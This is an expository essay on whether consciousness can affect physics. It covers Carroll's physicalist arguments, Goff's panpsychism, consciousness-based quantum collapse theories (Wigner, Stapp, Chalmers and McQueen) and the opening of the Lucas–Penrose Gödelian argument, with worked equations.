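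Colliders might miss a much heavier particle, but astronomers' estimates of dark matter limit how common it could be. If its mass were 10¹¹ eV, there could be no more than about three per litre, or four in a brain. A new long-range force would have to be weaker than gravity at distances above a tenth of a millimetre, and at most a millionth as strong as electromagnetism at the distance between neighbouring atoms. A millionth of the energy of a carbon bond is several thousand times less than the energy of random molecular motion at body temperature.

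### Equations with a mental term

Carroll says that any mental properties added to the basic description of matter either change how matter behaves or don't. If they do, he asks those who propose them for the new equations.

One place to put a mental term is the Born rule. For an outcome a with amplitude ψ_a, the standard rule is p(a) = |ψ_a|². Carroll suggests what a modified rule might look like:

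p(a) = f(ψ_a, M_a)

M_a stands for some mental feature of the situation. Such a rule could change the rate of chemical reactions in a brain, and so what the person does, without showing up in experiments on unconscious equipment. Carroll leaves f unspecified, but one simple choice is p(a) = |ψ_a|²(1 + M_a). In the earlier example of the electron with amplitudes 0.6 for up and 0.8 for down, if somebody's mental state makes M equal to 0.05 for up, the chance of up rises from 0.36 to 0.378. The two chances have to add up to 1, so M for down must be about −0.028, and the chance of down falls from 0.64 to 0.622. A serious theory would have to specify what M is, how it changes over time and why its values always keep the chances adding up to 1. It would also have to predict how large the shifts are, so that experimenters could look for them.

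The other option is to change the law by which the fields evolve between measurements. A particle's mass and charge might become functions m(S) and q(S) of the situation S it is in, including the situation's mental features. A small change would be enough to alter a brain's chemistry, but it would create or destroy energy. An electron at rest has an energy of 511,000 eV, so changing its mass by one part in 100,000 would add or remove about 5 eV, more than the energy of a carbon bond. Anyone proposing such a theory would have to explain where this energy comes from or goes.

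Panpsychists also cannot easily claim that electrons have varying mental states. Physicists have to count both of an electron's spin states when they calculate how often electrons scatter off one another. If each electron could also be either happy or sad, there would be more states to count, and the predicted rates would clearly differ from the measured ones. Carroll allows that all electrons might be happy all the time, but then their happiness would make no difference to anything. Supposing that mental states do not count in the way physical states do avoids the conflict with experiment, but makes it less clear what a mental state of an electron is.

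Kent thinks that the arguments for panpsychism and dualism, like James's argument, suggest new dynamical laws. Carroll accepts that neither pure thought nor existing data can rule out such laws. They disagree about how likely the laws are, and nobody has the equations for them yet.

### Zombies who write philosophy

Suppose instead that the mental properties do not affect how matter behaves. Carroll compares two worlds that both obey the Core Theory exactly. One is purely physical, while in the other everything physical is fundamentally mental. The same particles move in the same way in both worlds, so people in both cry at funerals and describe the redness of red. On the panpsychist's view, the purely physical world contains no experience, yet a zombie Goff there writes the same book defending panpsychism and a zombie Carroll writes the same reply.

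Russell had accepted much of this. He thought that if the laws of physics hold for human bodies, a physicist could in principle predict what people will say and write and whether they will commit murder, though perhaps not what they will think. In his example, Shakespeare's thoughts affected other people only through black marks on white paper, and making those marks was a movement of matter like any other. Russell allowed one possible exception, that such movements might depend on tiny events in the brain that physical laws do not fully determine, and in 1927 he wrote that "perhaps the electron jumps when it likes".

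Carroll uses the two worlds to argue for physicalism. When a woman says "I have experiences that no zombie could have", her words are movements of matter with the same physical causes in both worlds. The mental nature of matter plays no part in producing the words in the physical world, so in Carroll's view it can't explain them in the mental world either. Her words are then no evidence that she lives in the mental world, even though the conviction behind such words was the reason for adding mental properties to physics.

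This extends a familiar objection to epiphenomenalism. Chalmers replies that a person's evidence for her experience is the experience itself, which a zombie lacks, and not what she says about it. This answers the charge that she can't know she is conscious, but it doesn't explain why the words her brain produces are true, since it would have produced the same words without the experience. Anyone who leaves the laws of physics unchanged and thinks zombies are possible has to accept that experience is not needed to explain why philosophers write about it.

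Carroll also reverses the usual zombie argument. A physicalist can conceive of a world in which purely physical stuff, suitably arranged, is conscious. If whatever is conceivable is possible, such a world is possible. But if that physical arrangement is enough for consciousness, zombies are impossible. Carroll says that several philosophers made versions of this argument before him, and that neither it nor the original will persuade the other side. The reversed argument is a problem mainly for people who find both zombies and physicalist consciousness conceivable, because they have to give up the rule that whatever is conceivable is possible.

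### Chess pieces, tables and computers

Goff replied to Carroll in *Putting Consciousness First*, part of a journal issue about his book *Galileo's Error* (2019). He argues that charge is a form of consciousness. He therefore rejects the picture in which a physical property causes a separate mental one, which then either causes behaviour or does nothing. On his view, physicists who describe how charges attract and repel are describing what a form of consciousness does without knowing that it is consciousness, much as someone can play chess without knowing what the pieces are made of. Carroll had objected that an electron's charge never changes, whereas conscious states do. Goff sees nothing incoherent in a very simple mind whose experience is always the same.

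Carroll answered in his blog post with the example of two coffee cups, one on a wooden table and the other on an iron one. The iron helps hold up its cup, but the fact that the table is iron does not explain why cups stay on tables. He made the same point about software, which can run on different machines. If the same behaviour could run on either physical or mental "hardware", he argued, consciousness does not explain that behaviour.

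In *A Surprise Point of Agreement With Sean Carroll*, Goff took Carroll to have conceded that, if panpsychism is true, consciousness underlies behaviour as hardware underlies what a computer does. Goff could not see why consciousness should then get no credit for behaviour. A word processor would run on another laptop too, but the parts of this laptop still help to run it. Carroll did grant that the iron plays a role, so the two agree up to this point. They also agree that this form of panpsychism changes none of the Core Theory's predictions.

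The remaining disagreement is about explanation, and each side is partly right. If experience is what charge consists of, then it does have effects, and Goff's panpsychism is not epiphenomenalism. But anything else that filled charge's role would have the same effects. Russell noted in 1927 that events with the same structure but different qualities might take the same place in a causal series, and that a physicist could not tell them apart. So if the kinds of experience that underlie avoidance and approach were swapped, nobody would behave any differently. Goff's view therefore leaves James's puzzle about pain and harm unsolved, and it does not explain why people describe their experience correctly.

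### Could brains follow laws of their own?

Goff also defends strong emergence, the bolder view that some complex wholes, such as conscious brains, have powers that nobody could predict from their parts. He imagines a superintelligence that knows everything about the particles in his brain and uses only the Core Theory to predict where they will be a moment later. If strong emergence is true, the superintelligence will get some of the positions wrong.

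Goff denies that this would modify the Core Theory. He takes the theory to be a complete account of what particles and fields do by their own powers, to which the brain as a whole would add its own contribution. But the Core Theory has an equation for how the whole state of the fields will change, and the equation leaves out nothing that could matter at the energies found in a brain. As Carroll rightly says in his post, if particles in a brain moved differently, the equation would be wrong there, whatever one called the extra influence. The law of gravity is different because it does not exclude other forces, so a magnet can deflect a falling steel ball without refuting it. Goff's bolder view therefore needs new equations, just as an altered Born rule does.

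Brain research may not yet be detailed enough to show whether strong emergence occurs. Goff used to accept the philosopher David Papineau's argument that scientists would probably have found it by now if it existed, but he changed his mind after talking to neuroscientists. One pixel of a typical brain scan covers about 5.5 million neurons and 220 kilometres of nerve fibre. When Goff wrote, researchers were about 70 per cent of the way through mapping the connections in a maggot's brain. They have since finished, and in 2024 others published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with roughly 140,000 neurons. These maps show how neurons are connected, but not whether chemistry alone determines what each cell does. Goff thinks that neurobiologists could find out. If some functions of the front of the brain turned out not to come from its electrochemistry, while all those of the back did, that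 would be strong evidence that consciousness is located in the front.

An earlier book by Carroll led the physicist Don Page to conclude, in *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings* (2020), that there is "virtually no direct evidence" on whether the Core Theory fully describes conscious beings. Carroll's evidence is indeed mostly indirect. It comes from collisions between a few particles at a time, and he relies on general principles to extend the results to brains. He concedes that existing data do not necessarily rule out laws that take effect only in very complex collections of particles.

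He regards such laws as a drastic step, because in quantum field theory a field at one point responds only to what the fields are doing at that point, so an electron could not respond to being in a brain rather than a rock. Bacteria change their behaviour when enough of them are nearby, but they sense their neighbours with internal machinery that electrons lack. Brains are also sparse by the standards of particle physics. If one divides a brain into cubes one electron Compton wavelength wide, a natural unit of length for such theories, fewer than one cube in 100,000 contains a particle. This makes it unlikely that the Core Theory fails in brains, though nobody has measured a living brain precisely enough to exclude a small failure.

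### What the argument takes for granted

Physicists expect any theory to look like an effective field theory at low energies if it obeys quantum mechanics and special relativity, contains particles at low energies, and implies that experiments far apart do not affect each other's results. Carroll notes that this is a "folk theorem", which nobody has proved rigorously. Each condition has good experimental support, but any of them might hold only approximately. A force that violated them might depend on the arrangement of particles over a whole region, so that a brain would produce it but a cantaloupe made of the same particles would not. Carroll knows of no careful study of this possibility and sees little reason to undertake one.

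Carroll also assumes that the world is entirely physical. The Core Theory alone therefore can't refute someone who believes that a non-physical mind acts on the brain, because she rejects that assumption. But Carroll can fairly demand that she specify how the mind moves matter and explain why experimenters have never noticed the effect.

Simpson (2024), in *Cosmopsychism and the Laws of Physics*, objects that Carroll also takes the laws for granted. Simpson argues that if the laws govern matter from outside, their fine-tuning for life suggests a divine lawmaker, and that if they only summarise what happens, which summary is best depends on human standards. He prefers the view that the laws express goal-directed powers in nature, and he proposes that the cosmos as a whole has a mind whose goals explain why the laws are as they are. This proposal is compatible with every prediction of the Core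 Theory, so Simpson is right that a fundamental mind need not change the laws. But his case depends on a disputed argument from fine-tuning, and a mind responsible for all the laws doesn't help explain why a particular person says that her hand hurts.

The measurement problem is a more serious gap. Carroll says that, given the quantum state of a brain, an equation determines how that state will change. This is true between measurements, but the Core Theory does not specify what counts as a measurement. Carroll replies that many-worlds, pilot-wave and objective collapse theories all deal with the problem in purely physical terms, so it is not evidence against physicalism. He favours many-worlds, in which the equation always holds.

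In objective collapse theories, however, the Schrödinger equation is not exactly right. In the best-known of these theories, the deviations are far too small to notice in a single particle but become important in objects made of very many particles, so collisions between a few particles hardly test for them. A physicist can therefore accept all of Carroll's collider evidence and still think that large objects, including brains, deviate from the equation.

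Carroll doubts that this helps explain experience. After a collapse there is still only a quantum state, and anyone who thinks that no physical state can account for the feeling of pain has no reason to make an exception for this one. He adds that if a separate mind triggered collapse, collapse would merely replace Descartes's pineal gland as the place where mind and body meet. But such a mind need not change the tested predictions of the Core Theory. It could determine when collapse happens while the Born rule still gives the probabilities of the outcomes.

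## Does consciousness collapse the quantum state?

The textbook rules of quantum theory do not specify at what point in a measurement the quantum state collapses, so it could collapse when the observer becomes conscious of the result. Von Neumann illustrated this in 1932 with a thermometer reading. A physicist can treat the warm liquid as the observed system and everything else as the observer. She can also include the mercury in the observed system, then the light that travels from the thermometer to her eye, then her retina, optic nerve and brain, but something always remains outside it to do the observing.

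In the electron example, the reader sees U with the same probability whether collapse happens at the pointer or only in her brain. Only someone who could perform the equivalent of the sideways measurement on the electron and pointer together would notice a difference. The chance of the result corresponding to "right" would be 0.98 if the state had not yet collapsed and 0.50 if it had. Air and light make this measurement impossible with an ordinary pointer. But experiments could in principle determine where collapse happens, as Chalmers and McQueen point out in *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function* (2021).

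### Wigner's friend

Von Neumann did not claim that consciousness causes collapse. The physicists Fritz London and Edmond Bauer came closer in 1939, when they gave the observer's consciousness an "essential role" in producing the new quantum state. In their account, the observer, unlike an instrument, can introspect. She knows that she sees U, so she can drop the other alternative. The philosopher Steven French doubts that the passage describes a physical effect of the mind, because London had a background in phenomenology, a school of philosophy that studies experience from the first-person point of view.

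Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize for other work, made the claim outright in an essay of 1961. Suppose that a friend of his reads the pointer in a closed laboratory while he waits outside. Adapted to this case, his argument runs:

1. If the Schrödinger equation holds for the friend, she and the pointer are in a superposition until Wigner asks what she saw.
2. But if he asks what she had seen before he put the question, she will say that she had already seen U, or that she had already seen D.
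3. So her experience was definite all along. A superposition would have meant that she was in "a state of suspended animation", which is absurd.
4. An atom in her place would have been in a superposition, and an experiment could in principle confirm this.
5. A conscious being therefore has a different role from an atom, and the linear equation does not hold for her.

Wigner also argued that physicists know of nothing that is acted on without acting back, so if the body influences the mind, the mind should influence the body.

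The friend's answer is weaker evidence than it looks. In the part of the superposition where she sees U, she says that she had already seen U, and the same goes for D. The many-worlds interpretation therefore predicts the same answers without collapse. *Quantum mechanics and dualism* (2014) makes clear that Wigner was committed to the standard theory, in which collapse is real. Even in that theory, the argument shows only that collapse happened before he asked, so the pointer could have caused it.

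Wigner gave up this view in the late 1970s. In a 1982 lecture he said that it invited the charge of solipsism, the belief that only one's own mind exists. Wigner could be sure only of his own consciousness, so he had no more reason to think his friend caused collapse than to think the pointer did. In 1984 he wrote that the physicist H. Dieter Zeh's 1970 work on decoherence had changed his mind. Zeh had shown that one cannot treat a large object as isolated from its surroundings, as Wigner had treated the laboratory. Decoherence still allows consciousness to choose the outcome, but it removes the observable contrast between the friend and an instrument, because both lose their visible interference.

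Few physicists today think that consciousness collapses the quantum state. At a 2011 conference on quantum foundations, 2 of the 33 respondents to a questionnaire thought that the observer has a special physical role, such as causing collapse.

### Stapp on attention

Henry Stapp, a physicist at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, thought the mind does more than complete measurements. In *Decoherence, Quantum Zeno Effect, and the Efficacy of Mental Effort*, Stapp (2000) proposed that attending to something means putting a yes-or-no question to one's own brain, such as whether it is in the pattern of activity that goes with raising an arm. The brain's state then collapses to yes or no, with probabilities given by the Born rule. The mind can't choose the answer, but it can repeat the question more rapidly by making an effort. Stapp thought this would hold the pattern in place through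 the quantum Zeno effect.

The effect follows from the Schrödinger equation. Over a short time t, the equation turns a state ψ into approximately

(1 − iHt/ħ − H²t²/2ħ²) ψ

Here H is the operator that represents energy and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Writing ⟨H⟩ for the average energy, the amplitude for finding the system still in its original state is

1 − i⟨H⟩t/ħ − ⟨H²⟩t²/2ħ²

The Born rule says to square the size of this. The term in t is imaginary, so it contributes only its square, and the probability of no change is

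P(t) ≈ 1 − (⟨H²⟩ − ⟨H⟩²)t²/ħ² = 1 − (ΔE·t/ħ)²

ΔE is the spread of the energy, meaning the standard deviation one would find by measuring many copies of the state. The chance of change grows with the square of the time, so halving the wait makes it four times smaller. Now let N collapses occur at equal intervals during a total time T. The system has to survive N waits of length T/N, and the probability that it does is

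[1 − (ΔE·T/Nħ)²]ᴺ ≈ 1 − (ΔE·T/ħ)²/N

As N increases, this tends to 1. Suppose a system with two states would, if undisturbed, change completely from one to the other in time T. With 10 collapses, it has a 78 per cent chance of still being in the first state at the end, and with 100 it has a 98 per cent chance. If the chance of change grew in proportion to the time, more frequent collapses would make no difference. Physicists demonstrated the effect in 1990 with beryllium ions. They used pulses of light to make the measurements, so the effect does not require a mind.

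Stapp connected this with William James's account of the will, in which effort keeps hold of a thought that "if left to itself, would slip away". In *The Quantum-Classical and Mind-Brain Linkages*, Stapp (2007) also applied his theory to binocular rivalry, in which people shown a different picture in each eye see first one and then the other. A model based on the Zeno effect fits the timing of these switches well. The fit gives his theory only modest support because, as Stapp acknowledged there, a theory can have a Zeno-like effect without involving Planck's constant, the mark of true quantum effects.

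### Can attention overcome decoherence?

Stapp accepted that decoherence quickly turns the state of a warm brain into a mixture of nearly classical alternatives, but he argued that rapid questions would hold a mixture in place just as well as they would a superposition. Georgiev (2014) tested this in *Monte Carlo simulation of quantum Zeno effect in the brain* by modelling an electron that can tunnel between three positions, A, B and C, in the voltage sensor of an ion channel. Ion channels are the pores that produce a nerve cell's electrical signals, and when a cell is close to firing, a single channel can determine whether it fires.

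Without decoherence, Stapp's mechanism worked. An electron that starts at A normally travels to C and back in a regular cycle. When the simulated mind measured its position 16 times per cycle, the electron had a 93 per cent chance of staying at A from one measurement to the next, and in one run it stayed there for 19 intervals. Georgiev then added an environment that periodically measures the electron's energy, which scrambles its position. After each scrambling, an electron that had been at A has a 3 in 8 chance of being there again, no matter how often the mind measures it between scramblings. The chance of finding it at A after each of 24 consecutive scramblings is less than one in a billion.

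The result leaves Stapp with a dilemma. If the environment in effect measures the same thing as the mind, it will hold the brain's state in place by itself, so the mind's effort adds nothing. If the environment measures something incompatible, it undoes the effect of the mind's effort.

Stapp had already replied to an earlier version of this criticism. He argued that a two-state system is too simple to represent a brain, that Georgiev had left out collapse, and that the mind need not slow decoherence. Georgiev answered with a theorem for systems with any number of states. It shows that if one averages over the possible answers, asking questions never reduces the entropy, or disorder, of the brain's state. He concluded that mental effort can only make a brain state decay faster. That conclusion is too strong, because in his own simulation without decoherence, measurement kept the electron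 at A without reducing entropy.

The dilemma does not depend on the theorem, though. Stapp's best reply is that decoherence takes time to build up, so sufficiently rapid questions might interrupt it. Georgiev instead models the environment as acting all at once. But by the estimate Stapp himself cited in 2000, decoherence in the brain takes at most 10⁻¹³ seconds, so a mind would have to ask more than ten trillion questions a second.

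Other critics object to the questions themselves. *On a Model of Quantum Mechanics and the Mind* (2014) points out that a measurement needs a physical set-up, such as the magnet that separates electrons or atoms by their spin, and a mind can't produce one by wishing. Chalmers and McQueen add that Stapp gives no law governing which question a mind will ask. He treats the choice as a basic process of its own.

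The philosopher David Bourget thinks critics of Stapp's theory should focus on problems other than decoherence. In *Quantum Leaps in Philosophy of Mind* (2004), he argues that Stapp's accounts of consciousness and free will are incompatible with each other, and that weakness of will would be pervasive if the will worked through the Zeno effect. That seems plausible, since effort could prolong a good intention but could not make the brain form one in the first place. In his reply, *Quantum leaps in the philosophy of mind* (2004), Stapp rejected all of Bourget's objections and presented his theory as a development of Bohr's and von Neumann's idea that someone has to choose which experiment to perform. But physicists choose experiments by setting up equipment, which gives no reason to think they can do the same inside their own heads without equipment.

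### Why consciousness cannot resist superposition completely

The philosophers Chalmers and McQueen propose a theory that doesn't need the questions. In their theory, collapse always occurs in consciousness and in the brain state that corresponds to each total experience. The electron, the pointer, the reader's eye and the early stages of her visual processing may all enter a superposition. When the signal reaches the brain processes that correspond to experience, everything entangled with them collapses to U or D, with the usual probabilities.

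Physicists tend to reject theories in which consciousness collapses the quantum state because they seem to make the mind non-physical. Philosophers tend to reject a non-physical mind that acts on the brain because physics has no gap for it to fill. But collapse is such a gap, so neither objection has much force against someone who accepts both a non-physical mind and collapse by consciousness. The theory doesn't require a non-physical mind, though, since a physicalist can identify experience with the brain state that collapses.

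The simplest version forbids superpositions of consciousness, as Wigner suggested by calling them "absurd". It fails because of the Zeno effect. Forbidding a superposition of two states is mathematically the same as continuously measuring which one is present, which makes N infinite in the derivation above and the chance of change zero. For example, a sleeper's brain cannot reach the waking state without first passing through a superposition that is nearly all sleep with a trace of waking. If that superposition collapses at once, it almost certainly collapses back to sleep, so nobody could ever wake up. For the same reason, consciousness could never have arisen in a universe that began without it.

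### Integrated information

Chalmers and McQueen therefore allow superpositions of consciousness but make them unstable. A superposition of two very different experiences should not last long, so they need a measure of how different two experiences are. They take one from integrated information theory, without endorsing the theory.

Tononi based the theory on two features of experience. Each experience rules out an enormous number of others, and it does not divide into independent parts. A digital camera with a million light sensors has 2^1,000,000 possible states, but each sensor works alone, so the camera as a whole has no integrated information. The quantity Φ measures how much the present state of a network constrains its past and future states beyond what the parts would do separately. A system is conscious if it has more Φ than any system inside it or any system that contains it.

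The simplest conscious system, on this theory, is a pair of units that copy each other at every step. If one is on now, the other will be on next. Without the connection, the other would be on or off with equal probability. The theory gives each unit a weight of 0.5, and cutting the connection shifts the probabilities for its future and its past by 0.5 each, so

Φ = 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5) + 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 1

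Φ measures only how conscious the pair is. What it experiences depends on its Q-shape, which lists what each part of the network implies about past and future states, and with what weight. The pair has a Φ of 1 whether exactly one unit is on or both are off, but its Q-shape differs between the two cases.

For the collapse itself, Chalmers and McQueen adapt an objective collapse theory by the physicist Philip Pearle. Pearle compares collapse to two gamblers who toss a coin for a dollar at a time until one of them is broke. A gambler who starts with 36 of the 100 dollars wins 36 per cent of such games, and the squared amplitudes in a superposition compete in the same way. The equation is

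dψ = [−(i/ħ)H dt + √λ (X − ⟨X⟩) dW − (λ/2)(X − ⟨X⟩)² dt] ψ

The first term is the ordinary Schrödinger equation. W is random noise, which plays the part of the coin. The constant λ sets the speed of the game, X is the quantity that resists superposition, and ⟨X⟩ is its average in the current state. If two alternatives have the values x₁ and x₂, the squared amplitude of the loser shrinks roughly as

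e^(−2λ(x₁ − x₂)²t)

Superposed alternatives collapse quickly if they differ greatly in X, and never collapse if they have the same value of X. In Pearle's theory, X is the density of matter. Chalmers and McQueen replace it with the Q-shape, using a separate X for each of its dimensions, and make the speed of collapse depend on the distance between the superposed Q-shapes. A superposition of seeing red and hearing thunder should therefore collapse faster than a superposition of seeing one shade of red and seeing a similar shade, even if all four experiences are equally conscious.

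### Should collapse depend on how conscious a system is?

Kremnizer and Ranchin (2014), in *Integrated Information-induced quantum collapse*, had already made the speed of a system's collapse depend on its integrated information. They define this quantity by comparing the system's quantum state with the state that remains after dividing the system into parts and ignoring the connections between them. For three particles in an equal superposition of all up and all down, it is 2 bits. A system with more integrated information collapses faster, but always to a definite position. The content of an experience therefore makes no difference, and Chalmers and McQueen object that this gives consciousness at best a limited role.

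In 2018 Okon and Sebastián proposed a third arrangement in *A Consciousness-Based Quantum Objective Collapse Model*. They use Φ itself as the X in Pearle's equation, so a superposition of different amounts of consciousness collapses. They criticise Kremnizer and Ranchin for assuming that the amount always has a definite value, which a quantum property need not have. But Kremnizer and Ranchin calculate the amount from the whole quantum state, so it has a definite value even in a superposition.

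Chalmers and McQueen think using Φ in this way is a fatal mistake. Suppose a screen in a dark room is in a superposition of blue and green. Someone who looks at it enters a superposition of seeing blue and seeing green. If the two experiences have the same Φ, then x₁ equals x₂ and she stays in the superposition.

Okon and Sebastián reply that each colour leaves different traces in the surroundings, and these traces affect the brain in different ways, so the two values of Φ will almost never be equal. Kent (2020), in *Collapse and Measures of Consciousness*, adds that brains are too messy for such a coincidence, since blue and green excite different cells and call up different memories. Even if someone adjusted the brightness of the green until the values matched, they would soon differ again. Kent is probably right about people. The two-unit network is an exception because it can have the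 same Φ in different states, but nobody has strong intuitions about what it would experience. Kent suggests that it might have no experience at all while in superposition.

Okon and Sebastián also admit a problem that has received less attention. Their equation removes superpositions of perceptions, such as seeing U combined with seeing D, but not a single, definite perception of a pointer that is itself in two places. Nothing in the mathematics makes the first kind of brain state more natural than the second. They offer an evolutionary explanation for why we perceive definite positions. They argue that a brain able to register either definite positions or superpositions would switch between the two at random and get no reliable information, so natural selection favoured brains that register only one. This explains why a brain should keep to one of the two, but not why it should keep to positions.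 The problem does not arise in Pearle's original theory, because the pointer itself collapses.

### Testing the theory on a pair of units

Since even two units have integrated information, Chalmers and McQueen suggest an experiment with a quantum computer. Experimenters would build the copying pair, put it into a superposition of two states with different Q-shapes, and look for interference. Finding interference would mean that either integrated information theory is wrong or consciousness does not collapse the superposition quickly.

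The idea for one version came from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. A quantum Fredkin gate swaps two bits if a control bit is 1 and leaves them alone if it is 0, so a control bit in superposition puts the pair into a superposition of swapped and not swapped. Physicists built such a gate in 2016, and it worked as quantum theory predicts. But information passes through the gate in only one direction, and without feedback Φ is normally zero. A proper test needs feedback that stays quantum throughout, for example between two trapped ions whose states are in a superposition of swapped and not swapped.

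Chalmers and McQueen expect the interference to appear. They say it would be "foolhardy" to bet against superpositions in larger and larger devices, and in 2019 experimenters saw interference in molecules of about 2,000 atoms. If it does appear, a defender of the theory could say that consciousness requires a minimum amount of Φ, or that collapse is slow. Either change would save the theory, but so far neither has any other motivation. Aaronson showed in 2014 that a large grid of simple logic gates can have more Φ than a human brain, although it does nothing that anyone would call intelligent. Such a grid would exceed any minimum that human brains meet, so it should cause collapse too.

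The decisive experiment would isolate a person completely from her surroundings and test her for interference, which may never be possible. A detailed simulation of a brain on a quantum computer is a more realistic long-term goal, but it would show only whether the brain's computations cause collapse, and biology might also matter. Physicists have another kind of evidence about ordinary collapse theories, because collapse tends to produce a little heat. Feldmann and Tumulka, for instance, considered a German cave that stays at 9 °C all year as a way to set an upper limit on this heat. It is hard to see how anyone could detect the same heat in a conscious brain.

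### Superposed experiences and the first minds

Wigner wanted consciousness to cause collapse because a superposition of experiences seemed absurd, but in the repaired theory such superpositions occur, perhaps in everyone most of the time. They can't be like double vision, because someone with double vision has one definite experience and reports seeing two objects, whereas someone in a superposition of seeing a ball on the left and seeing it on the right would report one or the other.

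Chalmers and McQueen consider two possibilities. A superposition might be an unfamiliar kind of experience that nobody can notice or report. Or the person might have both experiences, but there is nothing it is like to have them together. Okon and Sebastián think people would miss the superpositions for the same reason they miss very brief changes in the outside world. That may explain why nobody reports them, but if superposed experiences are possible, Wigner's original reason for expecting collapse no longer holds. Chalmers and McQueen concede that this is "a significant cost".

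The theory also has to explain what happened before there were minds. Penrose objected that the mutations that led to conscious life presumably depended on quantum events, so they would have remained in superposition until they produced a conscious being, whose existence depended on those mutations having actually happened. Chalmers and McQueen accept this picture but see no contradiction in it. For billions of years nothing collapses. Then, in a small part of the universal superposition, a creature with the right kind of brain evolves. Almost every time, the universe collapses back to a state without consciousness. But there are many collapses, and eventually one leaves the creature conscious and makes its whole evolutionary past definite. This is strange but coherent, provided that λ is small enough for the Zeno effect not to keep the universe unconscious.

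Relativity causes more serious trouble. Suppose two electrons are entangled, one on Earth and one on Mars, and a person beside each reads the result of measuring it. As soon as one reader becomes aware of her result, collapse fixes the result for the other electron. But people moving at different speeds can disagree about which of two distant events came first, so they could disagree about whose experience caused the collapse. The theory therefore seems to need a preferred standard of simultaneity, which relativity does not have. The readers can't use collapse to send messages, so the theory doesn't conflict with any experiment. Chalmers and McQueen set the problem aside because it affects all theories with real collapse. It may be harder to solve for theirs, since matter has a density at each point of space, while a Q-shape belongs to an entire network at one moment. Stapp based his theory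 on a relativistic version of von Neumann's, but Donald (2003), in *On the Work of Henry P. Stapp*, disputes his treatment of relativity and considers the theory underdeveloped.

### Would consciousness make any difference to behaviour?

If consciousness causes collapse, it is not epiphenomenal. When a collapse determines whether someone experiences red or blue, it also determines whether she says "red" or "blue". But the Born rule fixes the probability of each. Chalmers and McQueen agree that if brain states collapsed without any experience, people would behave the same way and would also say "I am conscious". No experiment could distinguish that world from one where consciousness causes collapse. The theory therefore does not explain why people describe their experience correctly or help answer James's question of why harmful things hurt. It could do either only if experience biased the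 outcomes of collapse. Chalmers and McQueen mention this possibility but do not find it attractive.

The remaining argument for the theory is that it solves the measurement problem, but Pearle's theory, many-worlds and pilot-wave theory do this without consciousness. Chalmers and McQueen reply that having rivals isn't by itself an objection, since every interpretation has them. That is true, but their theory uses Pearle's equation and adds a disputed theory of consciousness, superposed experiences and a still incomplete mathematical definition of the Q-shape. These additions give experience a causal role, but on a physicalist view experience already has one. Chalmers and McQueen present the theory as worth exploring rather than as true, and both have considerable sympathy for many-worlds.

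## Does mathematical understanding require physics that no computer can imitate?

Penrose also connects consciousness with collapse, but he thinks collapse happens by itself and gives rise to consciousness, whereas Wigner thought consciousness causes collapse. He came to this view through mathematical logic. Penrose (1996) recalls in *Beyond the Doubting of a Shadow*, a reply to his critics, that as a Cambridge graduate student in 1952–53 he sat in on a course that covered Gödel's theorem. Until then he had more or less believed that a mind is a computer program, and it had troubled him that some mathematical truths might lie beyond human reason. The course persuaded him that human understanding goes beyond any fixed set of rules and therefore beyond computation. If so, a brain must do something that no computer can imitate, and Penrose thinks the known laws of physics do not allow this.

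### What Gödel proved

A formal system consists of a language, some axioms and some rules of inference, all so explicit that a computer could check any proof. Peano arithmetic, the standard system for the whole numbers, uses the symbol S for "the next number after", so 1 is S0 and 2 is SS0. Two of its axioms are

x + 0 = x

x + Sy = S(x + y)

To prove that 1 + 1 = 2, we substitute S0 for x and 0 for y in the second axiom. This gives S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0). By the first axiom, S0 + 0 is S0, so the right-hand side is SS0.

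A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent system can prove anything, so a system is consistent exactly when it has no proof of 0 = 1.

In 1931 Kurt Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, which turned statements about proofs into statements about numbers. A computer can always work out whether a given number codes a proof of a given formula. For any system F that contains basic arithmetic, Gödel then constructed a sentence G such that

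G is true if and only if no number codes a proof of G in F

Suppose F proves G. Then some number codes that proof, and F can confirm this by calculation. So F also proves that a proof of G exists, which amounts to the negation of G, and F is therefore inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it has no proof of G, and G is true. This is the main part of the first incompleteness theorem.

The reasoning in the last paragraph is arithmetic about code numbers, and F can reproduce it. F therefore proves "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove that F is consistent, it would prove G, which a consistent system cannot do. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is the second theorem. Adding "Peano arithmetic is consistent" to Peano arithmetic as an axiom gives a larger system that cannot prove its own consistency either.

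Both G and "F is consistent" are equivalent to statements that a certain computer program will run forever, because each denies that a search for a certain proof will succeed. A simpler example is a program that looks for an odd number that is the sum of two even numbers. Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, explains that a consistent system with basic arithmetic never proves a false statement of this type. If the system proved that a program would run forever, but the program stopped after a million steps, those steps would also give a proof in the system that the program stops, so the system would be inconsistent.

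### The argument of Lucas and Penrose

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's theorem against the idea that minds are machines in 1961, and Penrose gave his own version in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). Unlike Lucas, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* explains, Penrose went on to draw conclusions about consciousness and quantum physics. The shared part runs roughly as follows:

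1. Suppose that some computer program could prove exactly what human mathematicians can prove in principle. Then a formal system F has exactly the same theorems.
2. A mathematician can see that F's axioms are true and that its rules lead only from truths to truths, so she knows that F is consistent.
3. She therefore knows that G, the Gödel sentence of F, is true.
4. F cannot prove G.
5. So she can prove something that F cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

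Hilary Putnam had already objected to a similar argument in 1960, and his objection applies to the second step. The mathematician can certainly prove that G is true if F is consistent, but F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, she has to know that F is consistent. If F is complicated enough to prove everything that people can, she may have no way of finding out whether it is consistent.

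Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, adds that F need not look like a simple list of axioms. It might come from a program that simulates an entire brain, takes in a statement and outputs "yes" or "no". Logicians can always convert such a program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be about as complicated as the brain, and nobody could tell by inspecting them whether they preserve truth.

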